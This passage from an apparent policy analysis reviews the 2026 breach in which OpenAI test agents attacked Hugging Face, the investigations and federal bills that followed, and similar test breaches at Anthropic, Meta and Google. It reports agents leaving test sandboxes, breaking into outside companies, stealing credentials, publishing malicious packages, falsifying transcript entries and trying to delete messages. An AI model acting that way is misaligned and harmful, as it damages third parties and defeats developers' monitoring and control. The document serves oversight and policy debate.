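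Wijk and colleagues defended the investigation as "an excellent precedent". They argued that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable, and praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions and collecting data during a busy period. OpenAI had shared more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted. No outside body had forced it to cooperate, and if it hadn't, the public would know much less about why the agents acted as they did.

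Their defence is persuasive if the alternative is no outside investigation. It is less persuasive as a case for handling future incidents the same way, because a company with more to hide could refuse access or agree only to harmless questions. Even in this case, where the company cooperated, it chose the dates and had the final say on what the public could read.

Separately from the joint report, Cotra published a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, in which she called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. She said she was not speaking for METR or the other investigators. As her essay illustrates, METR's staff have strong concerns about AI risk. They also have a reason to stay on good terms with developers, and the two could bias their judgement in opposite directions.

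### The proposal for a federal investigator

Soon after the breach, a coalition of AI policy, safety and research leaders asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation with support from outside auditors. MacKenzie announced the request in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a permanent body to investigate such incidents, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aircraft crashes and other transport accidents in the United States.

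The National Transportation Safety Board determines the probable cause of accidents. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The board can subpoena documents and testimony, question employees, and hire outside experts. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for it.

After the Hugging Face breach, an AI investigator with similar powers could have chosen which dates to examine and which questions to ask. For example, it could have asked why OpenAI restarted its tests in July and demanded the records from May. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, which preserved it as evidence, and a federal body might have been able to order supervised experiments on it. Under the proposal, the body would also work with groups such as METR, whose requests for data would then have the government's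 legal authority behind them.

Even with these powers, a government team would have faced falsified entries, incomplete transcripts and far too much text to read. It would also have needed a lot of computing power. The investigators' $400,000 of credits came to about $67,000 for each day on the premises, and OpenAI raised its usual limits so that they could use the credits quickly. An agency that relied on the company it was investigating for this help would be less independent than its legal powers suggest.

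The NTSB has had a related difficulty because it relies for some of its expertise on party representatives, who come from organisations involved in the accident, such as the aircraft's manufacturer. According to *National Transportation Safety Board*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, a study by the research organisation RAND recommended that it rely less on them and more on independent investigators. A body investigating AI incidents would probably find it harder to avoid relying on developers, because few people outside the largest ones have worked with their unreleased models.

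The proposal also needs to address the fact that a plane crash is public, while a developer may be the only party that knows its agents have left a test. Hugging Face detected its attacker but could not identify it. An investigator would therefore learn about many incidents only if companies had to report them, and companies might search less thoroughly for problems if each report could lead to a subpoena. METR's worry about discouraging cooperation applies here too. Protecting voluntary reports might reduce this risk, but companies could abuse that protection if it also shielded them from questions about their own negligence.

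Arnold and Llerena anticipated some other objections by proposing clear triggers for opening an investigation, limits confining it to the incident, and legal protection for some confidential information. They would also give one agency priority so that a company did not face several investigations of the same facts. Multiple investigations are a real possibility here. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists an official investigation by Alabama, and a Senate subcommittee planned its own inquiry. But those inquiries might cover whether OpenAI broke the law or misled the public, questions that a technical investigator would not necessarily decide. Giving one agency priority should not prevent others from pursuing them.

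The triggers for an investigation would be difficult to write. If the law required serious physical harm or large financial losses, the Hugging Face breach might not qualify. If it covered every time an agent broke a restriction, the investigator would have far too many cases. One workable law would require investigations of major intrusions into outside systems and let the investigator choose among less serious ones.

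### Bills that would create such a body

The idea of a federal board for cyber incidents predates the breach. The Department of Homeland Security's 2023 draft, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, would have placed one inside the department.

In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, which comes closest to what Arnold and Llerena proposed. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* links the bill to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and to concern that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they investigate themselves. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the bill would also create a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. That might have been a suitable place for OpenAI to report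 what its agents did in June, before they attacked Hugging Face.

On 18 November Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The board would need a majority vote to open an investigation. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, discusses the bill in the context of a series of technology outages, so test breaches may not have been the sponsors' main concern.

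| Feature | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Position in government | Independent federal body | Board inside CISA |
| Membership | Five people, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate | Subject to rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| Access to evidence | Subpoena power | Rules on access to information |
| Main subject | Major incidents in federal civilian systems and other systems, especially critical infrastructure | Significant cyber incidents affecting US organisations |
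| Power to regulate or punish | None | None, and its reviews would not assign liability |

Markey's board would be better placed to investigate a reluctant developer because it would have subpoena power and would not belong to an existing agency. A board inside CISA could use the agency's technical staff and contacts, but CISA depends on cooperation from technology companies. One of the three bills introduced alongside the ROOT CAUSE Act would formally make CISA's parent department responsible for working with the information technology sector on security. The NTSB, by contrast, is separate from the agencies that regulate and promote transport.

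Other 2026 bills include parts of the same idea, but no federal investigator. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve records needed for investigations, according to CFO Dive. If that duty had applied to serious internal incidents, it might have saved the messages that OpenAI erased on 6 July. The FRONTIER Act would combine incident reports with reviews by independent verification organisations, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That would make outside scrutiny compulsory, but the reviewers' independence would depend partly on who chose and paid them.

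It is uncertain whether either proposed board would have investigated the Hugging Face breach. SC Media says Markey's board would review attacks by AI agents on federal information systems or critical infrastructure, and a company that hosts AI models does not clearly fit either category. ExecutiveGov's description also includes other non-federal systems, and the board could examine near misses as well. The ROOT CAUSE Act's reference to US organisations seems to cover Hugging Face more easily, but a majority of its board would still have to consider the breach significant enough to investigate.

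## The federal bills and inquiries that followed the Hugging Face breach

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require the largest AI companies to keep the means to stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to stop those systems. It would not create an investigative board. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, made the Hugging Face breach their leading example. But the bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, and the breach began in a test.

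The posted U.S. House draft is dated 13 July 2026, three days before the breach became public, so the drafters almost certainly did not have the breach in mind when they wrote the exclusion. The sponsors had two days to reconsider the exclusion between OpenAI's admission and the bill's introduction on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), published on 26 November, quotes the same exclusion.

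### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The bill would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The bill would also cover a company that operates such a system, offers it to third parties and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

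DHS would act through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Within 90 days of enactment, it would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

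A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If DHS determined, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that such an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would check this through an audit, an inspection or a similar review.

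The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If DHS did not decide within five days, the request would fail. Within 60 days of receiving the order, the company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for violating the law and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Minor violations would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days of discovering them. DHS could also subpoena documents and testimony.

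The sponsors and their supporters described some of these powers too broadly. Under the draft, DHS can issue an order only after a covered incident has occurred. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu said DHS could order the shutdown of a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". In the same release, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk" of such harm. The draft mentions credible risk only in the section on the graduated measures that companies might have to be able to take.

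According to the release, the draft would also "preserve forensic records", but it requires this only after DHS has issued an order. That requirement would not have saved the messages OpenAI erased on 6 July.

### Whether the bill would cover the breach

The draft has four categories of covered incident. The table below applies these categories, and the draft's tests for companies and systems, to what OpenAI and the outside investigators reported.

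| What the draft requires | What happened | Does the breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| A system that cost over $100 million in computing power | Two of OpenAI's most capable models took part | Probably |
| A company that offers the system to third parties | OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol, but never released the research model | Yes for GPT-5.6 Sol, unclear for the research model |
| At least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous calendar year | OpenAI as a whole earns far more, but a new model may have had no sales that year | Depends on whether one counts by company or by model |
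| Either interference with a lawful shutdown instruction | OpenAI described no attempt by the agents to prevent it from stopping them | No |
| Or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage | Nobody died, and the known recovery work would probably cost much less | Almost certainly not |
| Or concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Agents falsified some transcript entries and tried to delete messages | Possibly |
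| Or pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend | Agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack | Yes, apart from the testing exclusion |
| In every case, an event outside red-teaming or other structured testing | The attack began in a test and reached another company's live systems | Probably not |

OpenAI could argue that the agents were still taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. DHS could reply that the draft defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place "in a controlled environment", and that OpenAI lost control of the environment when the agents reached the internet on 8 July. Hugging Face's live systems had never been part of the test.

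But the exclusion also applies to "other structured testing", which the draft doesn't define. Since the draft treats red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, "other" structured testing could include tests in uncontrolled environments. OpenAI's test had 898 set tasks and an automated scorer, so it was structured in any ordinary sense. A court might still decide that Congress could not have meant to excuse an attack on an outside company, but the sponsors should not rely on that.

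In May, agents tried to get around network limits during training, and others in a separate research project used exposed tokens to create repositories on Hugging Face. Training and research are not necessarily testing, so the exclusion might not apply to these smaller episodes even if it applied to the attack in July. To treat them as covered incidents, DHS would still have to show that the agents had pursued an unintended goal and not just used forbidden means to reach an intended one.

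The draft bill can be read as either covering or excluding unreleased models. It defines a covered system only by the cost of computing, and the requirement to offer systems to third parties appears in its definition of a covered company. Broadband Breakfast instead described that requirement as applying to covered systems. On one reading, OpenAI qualifies because it sells access to ChatGPT, and its duties extend to all its systems that meet the cost threshold, including the research model. On the other, the company has to sell the specific system for it to be covered. The second reading would also exempt a newly released model until the following calendar year, because the model would have had no revenue the year before.

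DHS could settle this question by rule, because the bill tells it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. It must consider, among other factors, the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI for national security, including cybersecurity. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would also determine which incidents the bill covers, but the draft doesn't extend that rulemaking power to incidents. If a court read the testing exclusion broadly, Congress would have to amend it.

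The sponsors' release is evidence that they meant the bill to apply to the breach. They wrote that GPT 5.6 Sol "went rogue, escaped its testing sandbox, and hacked its way into Hugging Face", and that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". But the same sentence describes future incidents as ones in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue or has insufficient guardrails". OpenAI had deployed a version of GPT-5.6 Sol but had never deployed the research model that carried out most of the breach.

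In the second incident, the Commerce Department imposed export controls in June on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call, Anthropic said the department acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

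The sponsors fairly called this an awkward use of export law, but their own bill would probably not have provided a better tool. The researchers had found a weakness in a safeguard. Nothing in Anthropic's explanation suggests that the model had resisted shutdown, hidden its actions or pursued a goal of its own, so DHS would have had no covered incident to base an order on. The bill's shutdown power is therefore not a particularly good fit for either incident its sponsors cited.

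There is good reason to exclude some tests, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it. A duty to report every simulated failure would overwhelm DHS and might discourage developers from looking for such failures. This is a practical concern because the concealment clause sets no minimum level of harm. A narrower exclusion would solve most of the problem. It could exempt behaviour that stays inside the test environment but keep the reporting duty for anything that reaches a system whose owner has not agreed to take part.

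Broadband Breakfast listed whether the bill would cover such an incident among the questions to watch at its 1 December conference, where Lieu was due to speak. Lieu's main public argument for the bill has been that it is urgent. In an August interview, he said that advanced models were "already doing, as you noted, unauthorized hacks of other companies" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). If those hacks also began in tests, the same question about the bill's coverage applies to them.

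### What the bill would have changed in July

Even if the exclusion had not applied, the bill's main requirement, that a company have a working switch to shut down its models, would have made little difference. OpenAI could already shut its models down, and it began to do so within hours of the alert on 19 July. In the week before that, it hadn't known that its agents were attacking anyone. Its monitoring and containment of the tests had failed, and the bill has no separate requirement for either.

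The duty to report would have had a limited effect too. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. The report would also have been confidential because, under the bill, freedom of information laws would not cover non-public information that companies submit to DHS. DHS would have to report to Congress only if it issued an order.

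The subpoena power could have been more useful, because DHS could have demanded the records from May and asked why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July. Both matters fell outside the agreement with the METR investigators. The draft lets DHS issue subpoenas for anything related to the new section, so DHS could arguably use one to find out whether an incident was covered.

The bill would penalize a company for failing to maintain the switch, report an incident or obey an order, but not for the incident itself. If the alert of 27 June had started the 15-day reporting period, a report would have been due on 12 July. A company that waited until 21 July would have been nine days late and could have owed up to $18 million. But that alert came from a test inside OpenAI's own network, where the exclusion most clearly applies.

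### The FRONTIER Act

The other main House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June, more than a month before the breach. The 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required independent audits every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

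Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party.

Its definition of a reportable event fits the breach much better than the definition in Lieu's bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes these four events as "critical safety incidents":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission;
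- harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, to have been foreseeable;
- loss of control of a frontier model;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The clause on loss of control has no exception for tests, and the clause on deception exempts only an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so deception during that test could still fall under the clause. A report would also have to specify whether the incident involved internal use of a model, which shows that the drafters were thinking about unreleased systems.

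The FRONTIER Act's weak point is that it doesn't define loss of control. OpenAI could say it never lost control in the serious sense that Bengio and colleagues use, since it stopped its agents within hours of the alert. DHS would face an exclusion it might not be able to get around, while the Commerce Department, which would receive reports under the FRONTIER Act, could interpret the vague term. The vague term is better than the exclusion for dealing with the breach, but developers trying to comply would find it harder to know when to report.

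The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to report much sooner, within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The table below shows when reports would have been due under each bill if the events OpenAI staff noticed had counted as incidents. The May date is approximate.

| What OpenAI staff noticed | AI Kill Switch Act, 15 days | FRONTIER Act, 72 hours |
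|---|---|---|
| Forbidden internet access, about 26 May | 10 June | 29 May |
| Agents' control of the package store, 27 June | 12 July | 30 June |
| The same store compromised and failing, 6 July | 21 July | 9 July |
| The link to Hugging Face, 20 July | 4 August | 23 July |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July. Before then, the government would have received a report about only the May episode under the 15-day rule, but reports about all three earlier events under the 72-hour rule.

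An earlier report would not necessarily have prevented the attack, because the bill sets no deadline for acting on reports. It would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post it would create, to review each one. A report might still have helped after 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed that an unknown AI agent had broken in. An official with access to OpenAI's report could have recognised the likely source. But the bill limits access to confidential reports to staff with a specific need to know, so this would depend on how the office handled them.

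The bill could also be used to punish a developer for poor containment. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If OpenAI had promised in its framework to halt tests after an escape until someone had verified the repair, restarting them on 7 July would have been a violation, and continuing until 19 July would have exposed the company to penalties of up to $13 million. A developer that had made no such specific promise would be less likely to face a penalty, although the Commerce Department could set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

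The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes an emergency power different from the one in Lieu's bill. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if no incident has occurred. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violators could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

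This power explicitly covers internal use, where OpenAI's problem arose. But the Secretary would have to find a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and the breach itself caused far less harm than either. The summary also describes the power as the only way a federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills, DHS and the Commerce Department might disagree about which could order a shutdown.

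### The containment amendment and the November revision

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted to add explicit containment guidelines to the bill in response to the breach. He said the bill assumed developers would do "a lot on containment", according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. As introduced, the bill relies on independent reviewers to judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate.

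His proposal addresses the cause of the breach more directly than a shutdown power does. Rules about particular technical defences might not have helped, because the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. A mandatory pause after an escape, with an outside check before tests restarted, could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face whichever flaw the agents used next. OpenAI knew on 6 July that agents had compromised part of its network, and it had restarted its tests by the next day.

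Ian Reynolds, who manages AI public policy at Hugging Face, called instead for better standardised disclosure and transparency requirements. That would make sense for a company that spent days investigating an attacker it could not identify, though disclosure would mostly help future victims.

Disagreement over preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal law on the same matter, has affected the bill's prospects more than any other dispute. The July version would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of laws the clause is aimed at. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal reports and sue to enforce the reporting rules.

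Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The three-year limit comes from the June draft. The July bill's summary mentions no end date, so the objection may apply more strongly to that version. At the same event, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, argued that companies need one national standard because he was concerned about the cost of conflicting state requirements, particularly for smaller businesses.

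The breach offers some support to each side. OpenAI, Hugging Face and the other services involved operate nationally, so requiring different reports to several states about one incident would be wasteful. But events in 2026 moved much faster than Congress. A federal law that fixed the definition of an incident in June would have reflected little of what the public learned about test breaches in July, and states could not have filled the gap.

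On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would displace only weaker state laws. *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The power to order corrections might have suited the situation in early July better than the emergency order, if officials could use it without first finding an imminent catastrophe. They would still have needed to know about the problem. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would expand incident reporting as well.

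Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. Her version may be a better response to the breach, but it would lose the support of Obernolte, the Republican who gave the original its best chance of passing a Republican House.

### Other proposals

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that they cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of AI systems launching cyberattacks without humans noticing or intervening. They used the case more accurately than Lieu's release did, because the failure to notice was central to what went wrong.

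The bill would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop ways to discover and control AI agents. NIST's guidelines would cover how organisations can track agents, verify who built them, monitor their actions and decide whether those actions fall within accepted uses.

Better monitoring could have prevented the attack, but OpenAI already had a monitoring system and was not running it on these tests. The company needed a reason to use the system more than it needed instructions. NIST does not enforce its guidelines, so a guideline would have changed the outcome only if OpenAI had chosen to follow it or another law had required it to. Verifying an agent's builder would not have helped Hugging Face much either, because an agent that breaks in with stolen credentials is unlikely to present accurate identification.

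An older bill, Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, might have revealed the problem sooner had it become law. Lieu cosponsors the bill, which has been with a House committee since May 2025. Some OpenAI staff knew in May and June that agents were getting around restrictions, and legal protection might have encouraged any who were worried and felt unable to persuade their managers to tell a regulator. However, OpenAI's account points to misjudgement and poor communication, not to staff who saw a danger and were afraid to report it.

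Other proposals would regulate developers much more heavily. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed requiring AI companies to hold renewable federal charters. According to Broadband Breakfast, her plan would send high-risk systems to isolated government sites for testing before release and let federal inspectors shut a system down in an emergency. Moving the most dangerous tests off a developer's network would have removed the route that OpenAI's agents used. But the proposal is about testing before release, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model.

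On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on developing or deploying "superintelligence", which they defined partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. The Hugging Face breach is weak evidence for such a ban. The agents were highly capable hackers, but fairly ordinary failures of containment, monitoring and communication let them reach Hugging Face.

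### Letters to OpenAI

On 31 July two members of the House Committee on Homeland Security wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to ask for a briefing. The letter was from Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

In their letter, Ogles and Ramirez were rightly concerned that the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and that the company "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". They did not repeat OpenAI's more flattering account, that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but wrote that the team "eventually" discovered it. They cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had not noticed the attack for a week, along with OpenAI's post and two other press articles.

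Unlike the sponsors of the kill switch bill, they also pointed out that safety guardrails can fail to stop an attack and then prevent defenders from studying it. Commercial models, for example, refused to analyse the code that Hugging Face had recovered. A rule that only required stronger refusals could make this problem worse.

Ogles and Ramirez asked OpenAI, whose own systems had carried out the attack, only for a briefing, and their letter contained no numbered questions or deadline. The committee's chairmen had gone further in November 2025, when they asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify in public about a crime committed by his company's customers. A briefing can help members who are writing a bill, but outside experts cannot check what the company says in it.

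Subramanyam and other lawmakers sent a separate letter on 10 August asking OpenAI to disclose more about how its models had escaped. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, revealing the missed warnings of May and June. The company had already promised the report in July, so the letters may not have prompted it. Senator Josh Hawley sent his 16 questions in September, when he could draw on OpenAI's admissions and the METR investigation. A subcommittee inquiry also has an advantage over a letter because a Senate committee can issue subpoenas if a company's answers are incomplete.

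In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three chairs. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, using members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence to find out what happened. That could give Congress information within days. But a caucus has no legal power to demand evidence, so it would be limited, as the METR investigators were, by its reliance on voluntary cooperation.

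### Opposition, and the bills after the midterm elections

President Trump rejected the wider case for regulation. On 14 September, after several AI executives had called for slower development, he asked on Truth Social when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The day before, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

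Neither argument deals with the breach. Someone can find predictions of human extinction absurd and still want a company to report that its software has broken into another company. Trump's suspicion of the executives' motives is more reasonable, since large companies can often afford compliance costs that would ruin smaller competitors. The thresholds in both House bills reduce that concern, because the AI Kill Switch Act and the heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act apply only to very large developers. The history of Lieu's bill gives some support to Johnson's caution, since a few more weeks of drafting might have produced a definition that fit the sponsors' own example.

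The administration had also tried to restrain state regulation. A December 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected.

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November midterm elections, and they take control of Congress in January. On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, the fourth-highest position in their leadership. He told Bloomberg Government that Congress could still pass his bill in the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

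| Proposal | Position around the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November; Lieu wants a vote before January |
| FRONTIER Act | Referred to two House committees in July; Trahan had outlined a revision, with the full text still to come in late November |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced on 9 September, with formal introduction still to come a week later |
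| National AI Charter Act | A framework that Jayapal has proposed |

Saxena reported that Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote. By late November his main partner was rewriting the bill, and Democrats had less reason to accept a compromise on state laws because they could write their own version in January. Lieu was also drafting a broader bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and said he would reject any federal standard that prevented states from going further.

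A Democratic majority will find it easier to investigate than to legislate. Committee chairs can issue subpoenas without the president's agreement, and Democrats and their allies have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A bill still needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and a majority of 56 senators would need Republican help even to end a filibuster. Congress may therefore demand OpenAI's records from May to July well before any new law requires the company to keep its agents contained.

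## Other test breaches disclosed in 2026

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar cases. By mid-September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all acknowledged further test breaches, in which a model under evaluation entered a real outside system. The contractor Irregular was involved in all of these tests. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, the internet connection was already open, so the models did not have to hack their way online.

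| Developer | When it happened | When it became public | What brought it out | Reported harm | Were the victims told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three cases | April 2026 at the earliest | 30 July | Its own review, after OpenAI's admission | Stolen credentials and user data, deleted records, malicious code that ran on 15 systems | Yes, though it had reached only two of the three by 30 July |
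| Anthropic, fourth case | January 2026 | 9 September | A further search in August | Entry into third parties' systems | Yes |
| OpenAI | Not stated | 4 August | A notice from Irregular on 29 July | Entry into one website and use of its credentials | Yes |
| Meta | Not stated | 5 August | A press report | Changes to one company's internal systems, according to an unnamed source | Irregular says affected parties were told |
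| Google | May 2026 | 18 September | Questions from the *Wall Street Journal* | Entry into three companies' systems; Google says it did no harm | Unclear |

No victim seems to have spoken publicly, so the accounts of harm come from the developers, Irregular and unnamed press sources. There is nothing comparable to Hugging Face's own logs to check them against.

### What the developers reported

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six runs led to intrusions at three organisations. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and its instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access.

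In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems ran, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it identified the target as real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had noticed the intrusions.

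While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first review had missed. The set included a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Its September account also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the July post had not mentioned.

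OpenAI's case came to light through its contractor, Irregular. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its model had attacked a real website, mistaking it for part of the simulation. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's data, but had not finished its audit.

Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the breach to Fortune (2026) and other outlets on the day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a preview of a new coding agent. The company would not tell NPR (2026) anything more about what the model did.

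Google had known about its three intrusions since July but confirmed them only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked, according to the newspaper's report, quoted by Willison (2026) in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*. It had therefore kept silent for at least seven weeks. Google said the breaches did not warrant disclosure because its model, Gemini, had caused no harm and had ended each intrusion once it recognised that the company was real.

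Stopping is better than carrying on, as Opus 4.7 did, but Google's reasoning makes the company responsible the only judge of harm. Anthropic's first account of the harm it caused was incomplete, and Google's could be too. Even if an outsider leaves quickly, the company whose protected systems were entered may also need to replace credentials and check for damage.

### The contractor behind the tests

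Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a Tel Aviv security-testing company, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). Developers hire it to test how well an unreleased model can hack. It builds simulated networks and typically runs thousands of simulations, with results due in 48 to 72 hours.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem mainly to one scenario, in which a model had to help a malicious employee gain access to a company's data. Irregular's engineers invented a company name without realising that it matched a real internet domain. The instructions gave the correct addresses inside the simulation, but in a handful of runs models went to the real site instead. Irregular said such incidents had occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations and were hard to spot because they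 usually came after hundreds of steps, in logs already full of simulated attacks.

The companies' explanations for the open connection differ. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all called it a misconfiguration, but Anthropic also referred to a "misunderstanding" with its partner. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said that the tests had internet access for realism, and that the developers and the tester had not fully agreed on procedures. A technical check before each test would be the obvious remedy for a wrong setting, but if the two sides expected different things, they also needed a written agreement on what the model could reach.

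Irregular's account conflicts with its customers' accounts in two places. Irregular traced the issue to a single scenario, but Anthropic wrote that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Irregular also said it waited to publish until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, but *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (Johnson, 2026) covered its post on 17 August, a month before Google commented.

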